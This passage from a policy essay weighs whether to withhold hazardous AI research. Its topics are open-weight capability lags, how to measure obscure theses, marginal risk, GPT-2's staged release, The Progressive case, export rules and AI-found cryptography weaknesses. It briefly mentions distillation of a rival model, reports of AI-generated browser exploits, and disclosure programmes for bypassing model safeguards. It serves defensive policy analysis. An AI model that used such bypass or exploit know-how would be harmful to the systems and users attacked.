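| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber test scores | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, November 2026 | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, November 2026 | First documented use on real software | 9.9 months (capable), 13.7 months (expert) |

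Lbath and colleagues regard the two longest figures as upper bounds, because a new model counts only after someone has tried it on real software and written about it. GLM-5.3, for example, came out four months after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners. In Anthropic's own comparison, it produced complete browser attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. But the figures are not strict limits, because late reporting can also affect the starting date. If a company had an expert system months before anyone described it, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

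Every row also compares an open-weight model with an older closed model that it has already matched. The average therefore leaves out any ability that no open-weight model has matched yet, just as a careless study leaves out methods that nobody adopted. AISI similarly says that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

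### What goes into a lag

These lags reflect more than the time knowledge takes to spread, including differences in computing resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai, which makes the GLM models), combined. A company with so much less computing can run fewer experiments, so it might trail by months even if it received every training recipe on the day it was invented.

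Experienced engineers can shorten the delay, and so can distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. With enough answers, a developer can reproduce part of the other model's ability without learning how its makers produced it. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to find out what makes it work so well.

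The lag between a closed model and an open-weight model that matches it can be longer or shorter than the time the knowledge took to spread, so it isn't even an upper limit on that time. Suppose a company releases a closed model in January and a rival matches it with an open-weight model in July. If the rival read the method in a preprint in January and then waited six months for chips, the knowledge spread immediately. If the rival worked out the method only in May, the knowledge took four months to spread. If the rival trained on the closed model's answers and still doesn't know the method in July, the knowledge will take more than six months.

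Release dates are a noisy measure of diffusion because either company may have had its model months before releasing it. The first company may have used its model internally since the previous autumn, and the rival may have finished in May and spent two months on safety tests or legal advice.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues separates the effect of computing from that of the other causes, but it doesn't separate those causes from one another. Tracing one method at a time, such as GRPO from DeepSeek to Alibaba, is slower but more informative, because the dates show when the method had spread, regardless of which chips either company had.

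The lag is still useful to someone worried about misuse because it roughly measures how long an ability stays behind a company's access controls, whether the rival read a thesis, hired an engineer or copied answers. But it can't show whether withholding the thesis would have lengthened the delay.

### A study of the hidden documents

No published study seems to have directly measured how much hazardous AI knowledge lies in theses or obscure reports. The existing evidence is about citations, search engines, famous cases and whole models. A direct study is possible and could combine all four.

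A study of discoverability would have to begin with a random sample drawn from the deposit lists of university libraries, preprint servers and research institutes rather than from a search engine. The sample would include documents of several types and languages, including theses that exist only on paper. A first attempt could look for something harmless, such as ways to train small models more cheaply. Looking for hazardous techniques would require a small group of trusted reviewers working in confidence.

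Reading every document would take too long, so a program would screen them first, and experts would then check a random sample of the ones it rejected. As an invented example, suppose the program selects 400 of 20,000 documents, and experts find 40 valuable methods among them. They also read 1,000 of the 19,600 rejected documents and find 2 more. At that rate, the rejected documents would contain about 39 valuable methods, so the program would have missed about half of the total. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two finds, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to about 140. Reading more of the rejected documents would narrow the range.

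The organisers would then have a set of useful documents found without relying on a search engine. They could give separate teams of people and agents the problems that these documents solve, and time the teams. Since the organisers would know which of these documents both teams had missed, they could also check how far the two-team formula falls short, which nobody can do in an ordinary search.

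To test whether the documents help, the organisers could ask more teams to solve the same problems and block the relevant document for a randomly chosen half. If 10% of teams succeed without the document and 30% with it, about 62 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using people would be expensive. Agents are much cheaper, but running one agent a hundred times on the same thesis shows little about other theses, so the organisers should use many documents and only a few runs on each.

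The organisers would also record which methods other groups adopt over the following years, and keep methods that no one adopts in the sample. If the list of documents were public, groups would adopt some methods only because the study had drawn attention to them, so the organisers would have to keep the list private until they finished counting adoptions.

Researchers who measure discoverability could withhold the details of their findings and still publish the totals. When the Livermore laboratory briefed officials on the Nth Country Experiment, it treated as unclassified only that the physicists had used no secret sources and that they had succeeded.

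## When withholding a document still changes the outcome

Whether to withhold a document depends on more than how hard it is to find. It may help both people who want to cause harm and people who want to prevent it, and either group might have learned its contents some other way. In their 2020 framework, Shevlane and Dafoe compare these effects to judge whether publishing research will increase or reduce misuse.

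### Attackers and defenders

Comparing publication with withholding starts with counterfactual possession, meaning whether someone would have obtained the knowledge anyway. Publishing a method adds little danger if attackers would have worked it out alone or got it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe advise considering all the likely wrongdoers, not only the most capable. An intelligence agency may employ people who could have done the research themselves, but a gang of fraudsters probably doesn't. Even when a publication gives attackers something new, it adds danger only if they can apply it.

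Defenders may already have the knowledge too. Large technology companies often have to prepare the defences, and they employ many AI researchers who could make the same discovery. If the knowledge is new to them, its value to them depends on how many more people will start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and what it takes to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

Knowing how an attack works doesn't always help people defend against it. A centrifuge design helps a government enrich uranium but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

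### Whether AI is like software

Researchers who published text-generating models in 2019 often borrowed their arguments from computer security. They said that malicious people could easily build such models anyway, that defenders need to study attacks, and that secrecy doesn't protect anyone.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept much of this reasoning for software. A programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix usually removes it completely, and computers install the update automatically. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well discover them without help.

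People who misuse AI often exploit social habits rather than software flaws. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. A bank or phone company could try to detect artificial voices, but it might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade detection. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

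Software's advantage has since shrunk. Disclosure still helps developers fix flaws, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that attackers can now exploit them cheaply before an update arrives.

Some AI systems have also become easier to repair. If someone publishes a way around the safeguards of a model that a company runs itself, the company can change the model or its filters for every user at once. It can't do this with an open-weight model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can recall downloaded copies. The 2020 conclusion therefore still seems right for methods of attacking open-weight models or deceiving people, but much weaker for flaws in models that a company controls.

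### What the time gained is worth

Withholding a document usually only delays its use, so the question is what the delay is worth:

value of withholding = harm avoided during the delay − defence lost − scrutiny and research lost

The last term is not in the 2020 framework, which deliberately leaves out benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress. Shevlane and Dafoe note that these benefits can justify publishing research even when it makes misuse worse.

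Suppose a student finds a cheap way to adapt an open-weight model to telephone fraud. The numbers here are invented. Criminals who use the method steal $1 million a month. Once banks know about it, they need six months to build a filter that stops half the thefts. The method will be out of date in three years.

If the student publishes, criminals and banks learn of the method at the same time. The criminals steal $1 million a month for six months and $500,000 a month for the other 30, a total of $21 million.

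If the student withholds the method, some criminals eventually rediscover it and keep quiet. The banks take four months to notice the thefts and another six to build the filter. If the criminals rediscover the method after two months, they have ten months without a filter and 24 with one, and they steal $22 million. If they rediscover it after two years, they still have ten months without a filter but only two with one, and they steal $11 million.

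Each month of delay also costs legitimate developers and outside reviewers $200,000 worth of useful work.

| Millions of dollars | Rediscovery after two months | Rediscovery after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Theft avoided during the delay | 2.0 | 15.0 |
| Extra theft later, because the filter comes late | −3.0 | −5.0 |
| Scrutiny and research lost | −0.4 | −4.8 |
| Value of withholding | −1.4 | +5.2 |

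The student should publish if withholding would cause a two-month delay and withhold if it would cause a two-year delay. The break-even delay is just under seven months.

The result also depends on the defence. If no filter could work, withholding would be worth $1.6 million in the two-month case and $19.2 million in the two-year case, since publication would give the banks nothing they could use. If the student had instead found a software flaw that programmers could fix completely within a month of learning about it, publication would allow one month of theft, while secrecy would eventually allow five because the programmers would need four months to notice the attacks. Security researchers distrust withholding because of cases like this, where it would lose $4.4 million in the two-month case and $8.8 million in the two-year case.

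The student could also tell only the banks, in confidence. The filter would then be ready in six months whatever the criminals did, and withholding would be worth $1.6 million with a two-month delay and $10.2 million with a two-year delay. Most of the damage from secrecy in this example comes from keeping defenders ignorant. The improvement disappears if someone at a bank leaks the method.

If the student's work were a general training method and legitimate users gained more than about $420,000 a month from it, publishing would be better even with a two-year delay, unless the student could tell the banks privately. Most methods for making models cheaper or more capable probably have far more legitimate users than criminal ones, so the case for withholding them is weak unless the possible harm is catastrophic.

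Several writers on AI policy put more weight on using the delay than on extending it. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) argues that restricting diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows and that it hinders good uses as well as bad ones. The paper recommends reducing the harm that a given level of diffusion causes.

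The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controlling the spread of nuclear weapons has been enormously expensive, but that governments could at least partly enforce the controls because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Copying a thesis doesn't require any comparable material.

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell nevertheless expect restrictions on access to some capabilities to become increasingly necessary. Such restrictions are compatible with preparing defences, which take time to build. A delay is worth much less if nobody uses it to prepare. In the fraud example, banks that had not prepared would face the same ten months without a filter, however long the student had kept the method secret.

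### When a document is "already public"

Withholding a document whose contents are already public is pointless only if attackers have that knowledge or could easily get it. That is safe to assume for a method that thousands of engineers use. It may well be wrong for a method in an uncatalogued thesis, which people would have to find and then manage to apply. In the biology trial, nearly all the beginners who had only the internet failed to complete the core tasks.

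A paper can also help readers substantially without containing anything new. The simplest way is to collect scattered results, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

Withholding a document can also change the outcome if the document confirms which published method works. Suppose ten methods are in print, only one works, and each costs $20,000 to test. A reader who tries them in random order needs 5.5 tests on average, or $110,000. A paper that names the right one reduces the cost to $20,000, even though all ten methods were already public.

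A translation helps readers less now that models can translate for them, though an English abstract still makes a foreign thesis easier to find. Code often helps more, and in the speedrunning benchmark even pseudocode helped one model much more than prose did. It is therefore useful to compare what a reader could do with the old documents with what the same reader could do, on the same budget, after the new one appears.

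Authors also argue that a rival will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set aside this argument, and the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature, and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten groups each publish because they expect the other nine to, the result becomes public even though each group might have preferred to withhold it.

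This is good advice for a conference, a funder or a large company, whose rules affect many papers. It is harder to defend for a student working alone. If nine other groups are about to publish, a student who holds back gives up the credit and delays nothing. The student would do better to contact those groups than to ignore them. The claim that others are about to publish also needs evidence, because an author who wants to publish has a motive to believe it.

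### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues developed a fuller version of this comparison for open-weight models. They want to know the marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to the risk that society would face without it. An analyst works through six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists.
3. Describe the existing defences.
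4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that these studies could still be right but didn't, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk.

They also tried the test on two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use AI too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models had made it much easier for people without technical skills to produce such images of a particular person. Many of the models ran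 on a laptop or phone, and nobody could withdraw them.

Their conclusion about software flaws is now out of date. It depended on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved, but open-weight models can now find and exploit flaws in real programs. The test is still useful because an analyst can repeat it with the new evidence.

The same steps work for a document if the analyst is careful with the second step. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a model that only repeats biological information from Wikipedia and so duplicates an existing risk. That is fair for Wikipedia because anyone can find it, but a model that found the same information in an obscure thesis could add a lot to the risk.

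Critics mostly object to the baseline analysts choose. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If the baseline keeps moving, every new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, if each of ten releases adds 10% to the existing risk, the total rises to about 2.6 times its original level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes comparing each open-weight release with the previous one as a "slippery slope".

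*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these frameworks allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that this would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues reply that companies can't reliably assess each other's models or safeguards, that some harms grow with the number of users, and that attackers may combine two models to do more damage than they could with either alone.

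*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using marginal risk for threats that already exist, but only if the increase is measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns that companies could each behave recklessly, partly because they expect their competitors to do the same.

Total risk can be very high even when each developer's marginal contribution is small. *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong discussion, gives an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The outcome depends on whichever developer succeeds first, and each has a 10% chance of having made its system safe by then. The chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89%. If one developer drops out, it falls to (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or about 86%, so each developer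 can truthfully claim to add only about three percentage points.

Research spread across several papers poses the same problem. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest judging a paper's line of research as well as the paper itself. Critics of OpenAI's partial release of GPT-2 in 2019 objected that the model's text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation, but other researchers soon began to remove that limitation.

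An analyst who compares every new paper with a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, will blame today's author for knowledge that has already spread, which withholding the paper can't reverse. Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding what to do with one document, but a conference or government that sets rules for many documents also needs to track the total risk.

The test alone doesn't settle the decision. Kapoor and colleagues say it doesn't weigh the benefits of release, can't account for risks nobody has thought of, and doesn't make developers cooperate.

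### Security by obscurity

The strongest tradition of opposing secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy obtains it. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) applies that tradition's lessons to AI. It concedes that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But relying on secrecy as the main protection is dangerous because it creates false confidence and keeps away people who might have found the flaws.

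Attempts to anonymise personal data are a good example. Organisations published datasets such as Netflix viewing histories, believing nobody could identify the people in them. Some experts had doubts, but little changed until researchers published working attacks. Organisations then became more cautious, although they couldn't take back the data they had already released.

AI research benefits from outside scrutiny. Outsiders found a possible flaw in the GRPO formula because DeepSeek had published it. If a company withholds a result as too dangerous, nobody outside can check whether it is dangerous or even correct.

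Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. He was writing about systems that their owners could redesign, and his principle doesn't require anyone to publish a recipe for misuse, which resembles the key more than the cipher. Unlike a key, though, a recipe can't be changed after it leaks, so a society that relies on its secrecy has the weakness Kerckhoffs warned about. Withholding a document makes sense as one layer of protection while people build others.

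*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* cites security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only when people study it and developers fix the flaws found. Few people study most theses, so publishing an obscure one may bring little of the scrutiny that supporters of openness expect.

A restriction can also draw attention to what it covers. In the invented example at the start, 5% of capable people found the thesis in a year. Suppose news of its removal makes half of all capable people look for it. The removal must then stop nine in ten of those searchers from getting a copy just to bring the figure back to 5%. If copies are already circulating, leaving the thesis alone is probably safer. Holding back a new document before anyone knows about it carries much less of this risk.

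Even a partial or brief restriction can matter. Kembery compares the spread of information to an epidemic. If each person who learns a method tells five others, 781 people know it after four rounds, counting the first person, compared with five people if each tells only one. A delay of days or hours may be enough for a company to repair a model it runs itself, but it would be of little use against fraud that banks need six months to counter.

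Evidence about a document therefore needs to show where most capable people fail. The table applies only when the possible misuse is serious, since there is little reason to restrict a document otherwise.

| What measurement finds | Decision it supports | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to find: capable searchers who know the problem rarely reach the document | Withhold it if it is new, or avoid publicising it if it is already out, and tell defenders in confidence | Rediscovery is close, or legitimate users would lose a great deal |
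| Easy to find but hard to use: people read it and still fail | Leave the document alone, and restrict the missing part, such as code or proof of which version works | AI agents begin to succeed from the text alone |
| Already in use: separate groups have the method working | Publish, and spend the effort on defence | A new document would make the method much cheaper or open it to many more people |

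## Ways of restricting publication and their record

A person who decides to withhold a document may lack the power to do it, because different people control the various ways of restricting publication. Most of these restrictions also let outsiders learn something. A student can request an embargo on a thesis but can't stop the examiners from discussing it. A government can forbid a company to export a file but can do little about a method the company has already posted online.

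| Instrument | Who controls it | What outsiders can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis embargo | University, usually at the student's request | Title, author and often the abstract |
| Review before publication | Employer, funder, journal or government agency | Little, if the reviewers stop the work |
| Delay | Author or employer | Everything, but later |
| Partial release | Author or employer | That the result exists, plus the released parts |
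| Access on conditions | Whoever holds the model or data | What the system does, but not how its makers built it |
| Private disclosure to defenders | The discoverer | Whatever the repair gives away |
| Legal control | Government, subject to the courts | Whatever comes out in the case |

Universities designed thesis embargoes mainly to protect patents and book contracts. An embargo often lasts a year or two, and the repository then opens the file even if no one has looked at it again. During the embargo, a searcher may still learn from the catalogue record that a thesis on a promising subject exists and whom to ask about it.

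Review before publication has an old precedent in cryptography. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, before publication. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. In 1978 the government had ordered him to keep a cipher device secret after he applied for a patent on it, but withdrew the order when he protested. A voluntary system covers only researchers who are willing to take part.

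In software security, private disclosure normally comes with a deadline. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws, gives a company 90 days to repair one before publishing the details. AI companies now invite similar reports about ways around their models' safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes advice from two British agencies, which said such a programme needs a clear scope and reports that are easy to reproduce. The agencies also warned that sorting through the reports can be a lot of work.

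### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

The best-known attempt to hold back an AI model began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could extend almost any opening text by several fluent paragraphs. Toby Shevlane, who co-wrote the 2020 framework on publication and misuse, studied the episode in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2022).

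OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and a paper on the method. It withheld the training code, the dataset and the larger versions, including one with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Date in 2019 | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| February | Releases the 124-million-parameter version | |
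| May | Releases the 355-million version | A Seattle team describes Grover, a similar model for writing and detecting fake news |
| June | | Connor Leahy announces a copy of the largest version, then decides not to release it |
| August | Releases the 774-million version | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen release their own 1.5-billion version two days later |
| November | Releases the 1.5-billion version | |

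Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had trained his copy of GPT-2 on chips that Google lent to researchers for free. He planned to publish it on 1 July but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. He still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous. But he thought researchers would need a habit of restraint before someone built a model that was, and he didn't want to undermine the first attempt to establish that habit. His copy also turned out to be considerably weaker than the original, so other people lost little by not having it.

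Gokaslan and Cohen had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University. They adapted Grover's code, used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and reported that their model scored similarly to OpenAI's on most tests. They argued that anyone with that much money could do the same, so releasing the model would add little danger and help people studying how to detect machine-written text.

Gokaslan and Cohen also had to rebuild the dataset, which OpenAI had withheld. OpenAI's paper explained that it consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points, and this description was enough for the pair to collect a similar set. They made theirs public within months, and Facebook researchers used it that summer to train a well-known model called RoBERTa.

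OpenAI had sole control of a working model of this size and type for at most 189 days, and it finished releasing its own model after 264 days. It used some of that time well, giving the larger versions to several universities and building a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time. A survey at Cornell found that people rated the largest version's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version.

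Even that detector would have been hard to use on its own. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 100 out of 10,000 articles were machine-written, it would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human articles. Only 95 of its 590 warnings (16%) would be correct.

In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may not be the reason, since criminals may have had no use for a model so hard to steer. Critics such as Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and making its results harder to reproduce. Partial release deserves some credit because it gave researchers a few extra months, which they used. But it offers little protection once a paper describes the method and training a copy costs no more than a car.

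### Delayed papers and rented models

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and from June 2020 let approved customers use it over the internet. This allowed the company to watch for misuse and cut off accounts, which is impossible with downloaded copies. Customers could learn a great deal about what the model did, but to train their own they still needed computers and engineers, the lack of which held back imitators for two years.

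OpenAI also delayed its GPT-3 paper, by about four months according to Ben Cottier's estimate. He estimated that DeepMind delayed its paper on Gopher, a better model, by about nine months. DeepMind published about a year after it had the model, so he presumably counted some of that time as the normal work of writing a paper.

The shorter delay may have mattered more, because publicity about GPT-3 strongly spurred its imitators. A four-month wait could have postponed their projects by nearly as long. But if others would have made the discovery about six months later anyway, as Cottier thought, a two-year delay would have gained hardly more time than a six-month one.

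DeepMind's silence about Gopher didn't stop AI21 Labs in Israel, Naver in South Korea, or Nvidia and Microsoft together from announcing very large language models in 2021. These companies had already read about GPT-3. But they couldn't learn anything from Gopher's success, because almost nobody outside DeepMind knew about it. This kind of secrecy depends on loyal staff and on few people knowing.

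OpenAI tried another partial release in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that it did not release. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians can trust a Lean proof without seeing the model, provided that it proves the intended statement. Publishing the other manuscripts without the model is harder to defend, because OpenAI conceded that they might contain errors and left much of the checking to outsiders, who also couldn't find out how often the model had failed. *Proofs and Prompts* (Planet Musings, 2026) reports on a Harvard summit, also in October, where 32 mathematicians worked on related questions, including how to disseminate research and how universities should collaborate with AI laboratories.

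### The Progressive and the library at Los Alamos

Governments can forbid publication, but the best-known American attempt failed within seven months. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources and interviews. The government went to court under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret as soon as someone produces it, even if that person never had access to secret documents.

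In March a federal judge stopped publication. He accepted that the article wouldn't let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. This argument about delay and the reader's resources resembles the case for withholding an AI method that only a well-funded group could use.

In May, Dimitri Rotow, a researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union, visited the library of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. He found reports containing sensitive design information on the public shelves, because officials had declassified them by mistake some years earlier. The government withdrew the reports and argued that its error had not made their contents public. The judge agreed and kept the ban in place.

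The reports had technically been public for years, apparently without anyone outside the government noticing. People found them only because the lawsuit gave them a reason to look. The lawsuit also suggested that Morland's account was correct, which was information no library held. He had pieced the account together and couldn't be certain it was right, but the government would hardly have gone to court over a harmless mistake.

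In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The ban delayed one article by about half a year and drew several determined people to the subject.

### What export rules leave alone

The US Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. They can apply even inside the country, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as an export to that person's country. But they generally don't apply to unclassified information that is already published, meaning that the public can get it, for example from a website or a library open to the public, and pass it on without restriction.

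This test depends almost entirely on whether a work is formally available to the public, so a thesis on an open shelf is outside the rules even if few people have read it. The rules also usually let authors publish their own unclassified work, so someone who would need a licence to email a technical document to one foreign company can often post it publicly without one.

In 1995 MIT Press published the complete source code of PGP, an encryption program, as a book. Export rules at the time restricted electronic copies but not printed ones, so people abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

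University research has a further exemption if its results are the kind that researchers ordinarily publish. Scientists can lose that exemption by accepting limits on publication for security reasons. If the technology is on the control list, they may then need licences for foreign students in their laboratory. The rule therefore discourages researchers from voluntarily accepting such limits.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its most far-reaching rule on AI models, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule excluded models whose weights anyone could download. In May 2025 the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Unpublished weights and training recipes remain subject to the general export regulations, including bans on dealing with certain buyers. Published papers and open weights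 largely fall outside those regulations, so export law can help a company protect an internal report but can do very little to restrict a preprint.

### Two sets of findings about encryption

Late in 2026, AI companies had to decide what to do with discoveries about the mathematics used to secure the internet. Two separate sets of findings became known within a week, and news reports sometimes treated them as one.

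Both concern public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key or check a digital signature. Most of it uses RSA or elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore approved replacements. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, grids of points in many dimensions.

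On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that unreleased Claude models had helped find. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), one paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only at sizes far beyond those in use.

A method can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose that an old attack takes 2^n steps for a key of size n, and a new one takes n^20. At n = 200 the new attack is far quicker, with about 10^46 steps instead of 10^60. But if everyone uses keys of size 100, the new attack doesn't help, because it takes 10^40 steps while the old one takes only about 10^30.

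According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, estimated that breaking today's encryption with Anthropic's method would take at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations. Anthropic still said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice behind the two standards. The other three papers raised its confidence in a less efficient kind.

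The second set of findings is more serious, and the details remain secret. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are in the mathematics, don't affect NIST's new standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. It is unclear from the statement whether both companies found the same weakness.

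| Date (US time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic shares its lattice findings privately with several cryptographers |
| 30 November, evening | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers, and the review group its assessment |
| 2 December, by early afternoon | The NSA issues an advisory, and three agencies a joint statement |
| 2 December, evening | Eight technology companies support the agencies' advice |
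| 4 or 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic say that they found the secret weaknesses |

The first date comes from *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says* in Coin Insider, a minor outlet, but Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026) also puts the private sharing in November. Most conflicts between sources are due to time zones. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) gives 1 December for Anthropic's release and shows the companies' posts under 3 December, because it was already the next day in India. The joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic is undated, but Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν* places it on Saturday 5 December in Greece, when it may still have been Friday in the United States.

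### What the warning gave away

The three agencies did not name the affected systems (The Paypers, 2026). Their joint statement seemed calmer than the NSA's own advisory. It denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat", while the advisory, as quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat".

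Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offered a way to reconcile the two. Nobody had told Mozilla what the discoveries were, but it understood that someone had made a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used system, and that the attack ran on ordinary computers. Its engineers assumed that a well-funded state might now be able to break that system. They called this an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets.

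Mozilla then changed Firefox to prefer the elliptic curve P-384 over two smaller ones, P-256 and X25519, when a website doesn't support the new standards. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had arrived at a similar list from the wording of the NSA's advice, which he read as a possible reason to leave some 256-bit curves sooner. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* stresses that this was his interpretation and that the NSA had not confirmed it.

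Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. According to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*, he advised people to treat anything that used RSA or elliptic curves as affected. That advice is so broad that it gives an attacker less guidance than Mozilla's choice of curves. Cloudflare revealed more by moving its complete switch to the new standards from 2029 to 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic brought theirs forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

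An attacker who read all this could reasonably conclude that the weakness was real and that current AI models could find it, and would know roughly where to start looking. OpenAI's announcement of o1 had helped competitors in the same way. But the agencies probably couldn't have avoided giving attackers this information, because companies won't replace encryption quickly without a reason, and thousands of engineers can't change their settings unnoticed.

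Defenders could also act on the warning without knowing the attack, by adopting post-quantum protection. In an Associated Press report carried by WSVN, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had this protection. He also confirmed that the secret discovery was different from Anthropic's published one. Many other systems will take years to change, so even a short period of secrecy is valuable if people use it to upgrade.

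Keeping an attack on encryption secret gives much less protection to messages that spies have already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Better encryption in 2027 will not protect a message stolen in 2024, and withholding the attack only delays when the spies can read it.

That day may come soon, because two companies found weaknesses within months of each other. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Theft is the other danger. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* describes a Financial Times report that put both companies at or just below level three on RAND's five-level security scale. Reuters could not verify the report.

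The NSA apparently wanted to restrict the research as well as the results. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a second-hand summary of the Financial Times, reports that the NSA asked both companies to pause this work or confine it to small teams in close contact with the agency. If so, the government was controlling publication through a request to two firms. Such a request is quick and needs no court, but it would have no effect on a laboratory in another country.

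### A harmless secret and a week of rumours

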